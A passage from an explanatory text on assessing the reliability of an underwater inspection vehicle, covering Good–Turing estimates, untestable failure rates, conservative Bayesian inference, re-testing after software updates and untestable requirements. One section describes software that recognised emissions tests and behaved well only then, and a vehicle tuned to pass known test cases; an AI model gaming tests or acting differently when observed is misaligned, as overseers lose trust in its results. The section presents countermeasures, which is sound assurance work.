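Records from service can give some information about events that nobody has yet seen. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is

$$\frac{N_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $N_1$ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. Suppose an operator has logged 10,000 losses of the pipe, and 12 causes appear exactly once, such as a shoal of fish or a plastic sheet. The chance that the next loss has a new cause is about 12 in 10,000, or 0.0012.

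To see why, we can remove one loss from the log at random and treat it as the next one. It would look new only if its cause appeared nowhere else in the log, which is true of 12 of the 10,000 losses.

The estimate is useful because it needs no list of possible causes. It suggests that the next 1,000 losses will bring about one new cause, so a supplier who claims that the list is complete is probably wrong. But it has several weak points:

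- The next losses must come from the same conditions as the logged ones. If the vehicle moves to a colder sea, the old log says little about the new causes there.
- The losses must be roughly independent. If one drifting net causes ten losses in an hour, the log counts its cause ten times, so a cause met only once no longer adds to $N_1$.
- Somebody has to decide what counts as a kind. If the operator logs "fish" as one cause, there may be 12 causes that appear once, but if the operator separates the species there may be 40.
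- The log must identify the cause correctly. A vehicle that mistakes a net for weak thrusters adds to an old kind when it should start a new one.

The estimate also doesn't measure harm. The next new cause might be a harmless jellyfish or a cable that traps the vehicle.

### Very low failure rates

For the most critical systems, testing would take impractically long. Ricky Butler and George Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* both made this case in 1993. They considered rates of around one failure in a billion hours, which civil aviation expects of its most critical functions. Showing such a rate by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one system or 342 years for a thousand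 copies running in parallel.

Butler and Finelli argued that designers cannot avoid this by having separate teams write several versions of the software and multiplying the versions' failure rates together. They reasoned that the multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and that confirming independence at such low rates takes as much testing as confirming the final figure.

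Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a system has run for $t$ hours without a failure, and nothing else is known about it, the chance of another $t$ hours without one is only about a half. If a supplier tests the underwater vehicle for 10,000 hours without a failure and then sells a thousand of them, the fleet will run another 10,000 hours in its first ten hours of service, and the chance that no vehicle fails in that time is only about a half.

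Later researchers mostly accepted this arithmetic and looked for other evidence to add. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes the main response, *conservative Bayesian inference*. Bayesian reasoning requires assessors to state in full how likely each failure rate seemed before the test, which they can rarely do. The conservative method requires only a partial statement, and then assumes whichever full version consistent with it makes the system look worst.

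Here is an illustrative case. The buyer wants a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 clouds. From the design and from earlier vehicles, an assessor is 90% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The least favourable assumption is that the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 with probability 0.9, and just above 1 in 10,000 with probability 0.1. After $n$ clouds without a failure, the probability that the vehicle is good enough is

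$$\frac{0.9\,(1-10^{-5})^n}{0.9\,(1-10^{-5})^n + 0.1\,(1-10^{-4})^n}$$

This reaches 95% after about 8,300 clouds. If the assessor had started 50% sure, it would have taken about 32,700. Most of the reduction in testing therefore comes from the assessor's initial confidence, so a buyer should examine the grounds for that confidence as closely as the test results.

Even this method can give results that are too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad studied records of software failures that omit the type of failure, such as a false alarm or a missed danger. They found that an assessor who tries to use such records cautiously can still be dangerously optimistic. The underwater vehicle's log should therefore record false detections of the pipe separately from missed ones.

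Another reply is to let the fleet grow in stages, which Peter Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping". A few vehicles operate first, and their safe record justifies adding more. Bishop and colleagues consider the practice inevitable, because any safety claim made before deployment has a real chance of being wrong, and they use the conservative method to limit the risk at each stage. The policy is sensible, but the first vehicles still go to sea with too little evidence to justify a large fleet.

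### When the system changes after the test

A large fleet gathers evidence quickly, but its software rarely stays the same for long. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show that they match the US death rate. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes how Tesla collects data from the cars it has sold, trains new models on it and updates all the vehicles together. If each update counts as a new system, miles driven before the update can't be counted towards that total.

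For systems based on machine learning, there is reason to repeat the tests from the start when new training data changes the model's parameters. Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) observed in *Grand Challenges in Resilience* that the reported robustness of most defences against manipulated inputs would not hold after such a change.

Discarding all the old evidence would also be wasteful. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses the conservative method to reuse some of it. In its example, the car stays the same but the season changes, so evidence from autumn and winter has to support a claim about spring and summer. The assessor states how strongly they believe that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones, and that belief reduces the amount of new driving needed.

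Because a change can be harmful, an assessor who says it leaves the vehicle "no worse" needs a reason, such as a repeat of every earlier test on the new software. Even those tests cover only the old disturbances. If spring brings algae that the winter tests never included, the vehicle will pass the repeated tests but may still lose the pipe.

Some systems keep learning in service, so after a month no two vehicles are alike and none matches the one that was tested. For such systems, a tester can test the learning procedure as well as its result. Each trial would start with a fresh vehicle, expose it to a random month of simulated experience and check whether it still meets the requirement. If all of 300 trials succeed, the tester can be 95% confident that the chance of a month's learning making a vehicle fail the requirement is below 1%, provided that real months resemble the simulated ones.

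### When the supplier knows the test

A test loses value once the supplier can prepare for it. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only then. The problem can also arise without cheating. Bagchi and colleagues point out that designers of defences usually assume a particular attack, and that the defences offer little or no guarantee if the attack changes even slightly. A supplier who keeps adjusting the vehicle until it passes 50 known silt clouds may likewise have a vehicle that handles only those 50.

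The buyer can draw new clouds from an agreed range after the supplier has finalized the software. The contract should also limit the number of attempts or count the failures from all of them. A vehicle that fails on 2% of clouds has a 13% chance of getting through a test of 100 new clouds without a failure, but a 76% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts with new clouds each time.

### Should anyone write a requirement that nobody can test?

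Engineers disagree about what to do with a requirement such as "the vehicle shall be lost no more than once in a million dives, whatever happens". ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, the international standard for requirements engineering, lists verifiability among the characteristics of a good requirement, and many engineers would delete this one. If no test can show that the vehicle fails the requirement, the buyer can't reject it, and the supplier can't tell when the work is finished. The requirement may also do harm, because a figure in a contract looks as if someone has demonstrated it.

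The argument for keeping a resilience requirement that can't be tested is that the need is real whether or not anyone can test for it. A rule that allowed only testable requirements would leave out the disturbances that worry operators most, and designers would then have no reason to spend money on protecting against them, for example by adding a second battery.

A workable compromise is to divide the sentence. The part that a test can settle stays a requirement. The rest becomes a written environment assumption, with a duty to watch whether it holds and a response if it doesn't. For the underwater vehicle (all figures except the five seconds and the 20 metres are illustrative):

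> In silt that reduces visibility to between 5 and 20 metres, the vehicle shall regain sight of the pipe within five seconds. The supplier shall demonstrate this without a failure on 3,000 silt clouds sampled after the software is frozen. This requirement assumes that silt causes at least 99% of losses of the pipe. An inspector shall record the cause of every loss from the video. If four or more losses in a block of 100 have another cause, or a cause the inspector cannot identify, the operator shall suspend diving until both parties have revised the requirement.

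With a threshold of four, a block of 100 sets off a false alarm about 2% of the time if exactly 1% of losses have other causes. If the true share is 5%, the probability of detecting the change is about 74% in the first block and about 93% within the first two. A threshold of three would catch the change sooner but suspend more dives unnecessarily.

A fair objection is that calling something an assumption frees the supplier from responsibility for it. Under this wording, a supplier whose vehicle is lost in a net can say that nets were never part of the requirement. The contract should therefore state who pays when an assumption fails. The buyer should also refuse assumptions about things the supplier controls, such as the camera lens staying clean.

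Monitoring, like testing, can't easily confirm assumptions about very rare events. An operator can check an assumed rate of one loss in a hundred within a few weeks, but confirming a rate of one event in a million dives would take about three million dives without that event. Writing down the assumption still makes clear which risk the operator is accepting. An operator who finds that risk too high needs a design that doesn't depend on the assumption, such as the ballast weight that drops off when the power fails.
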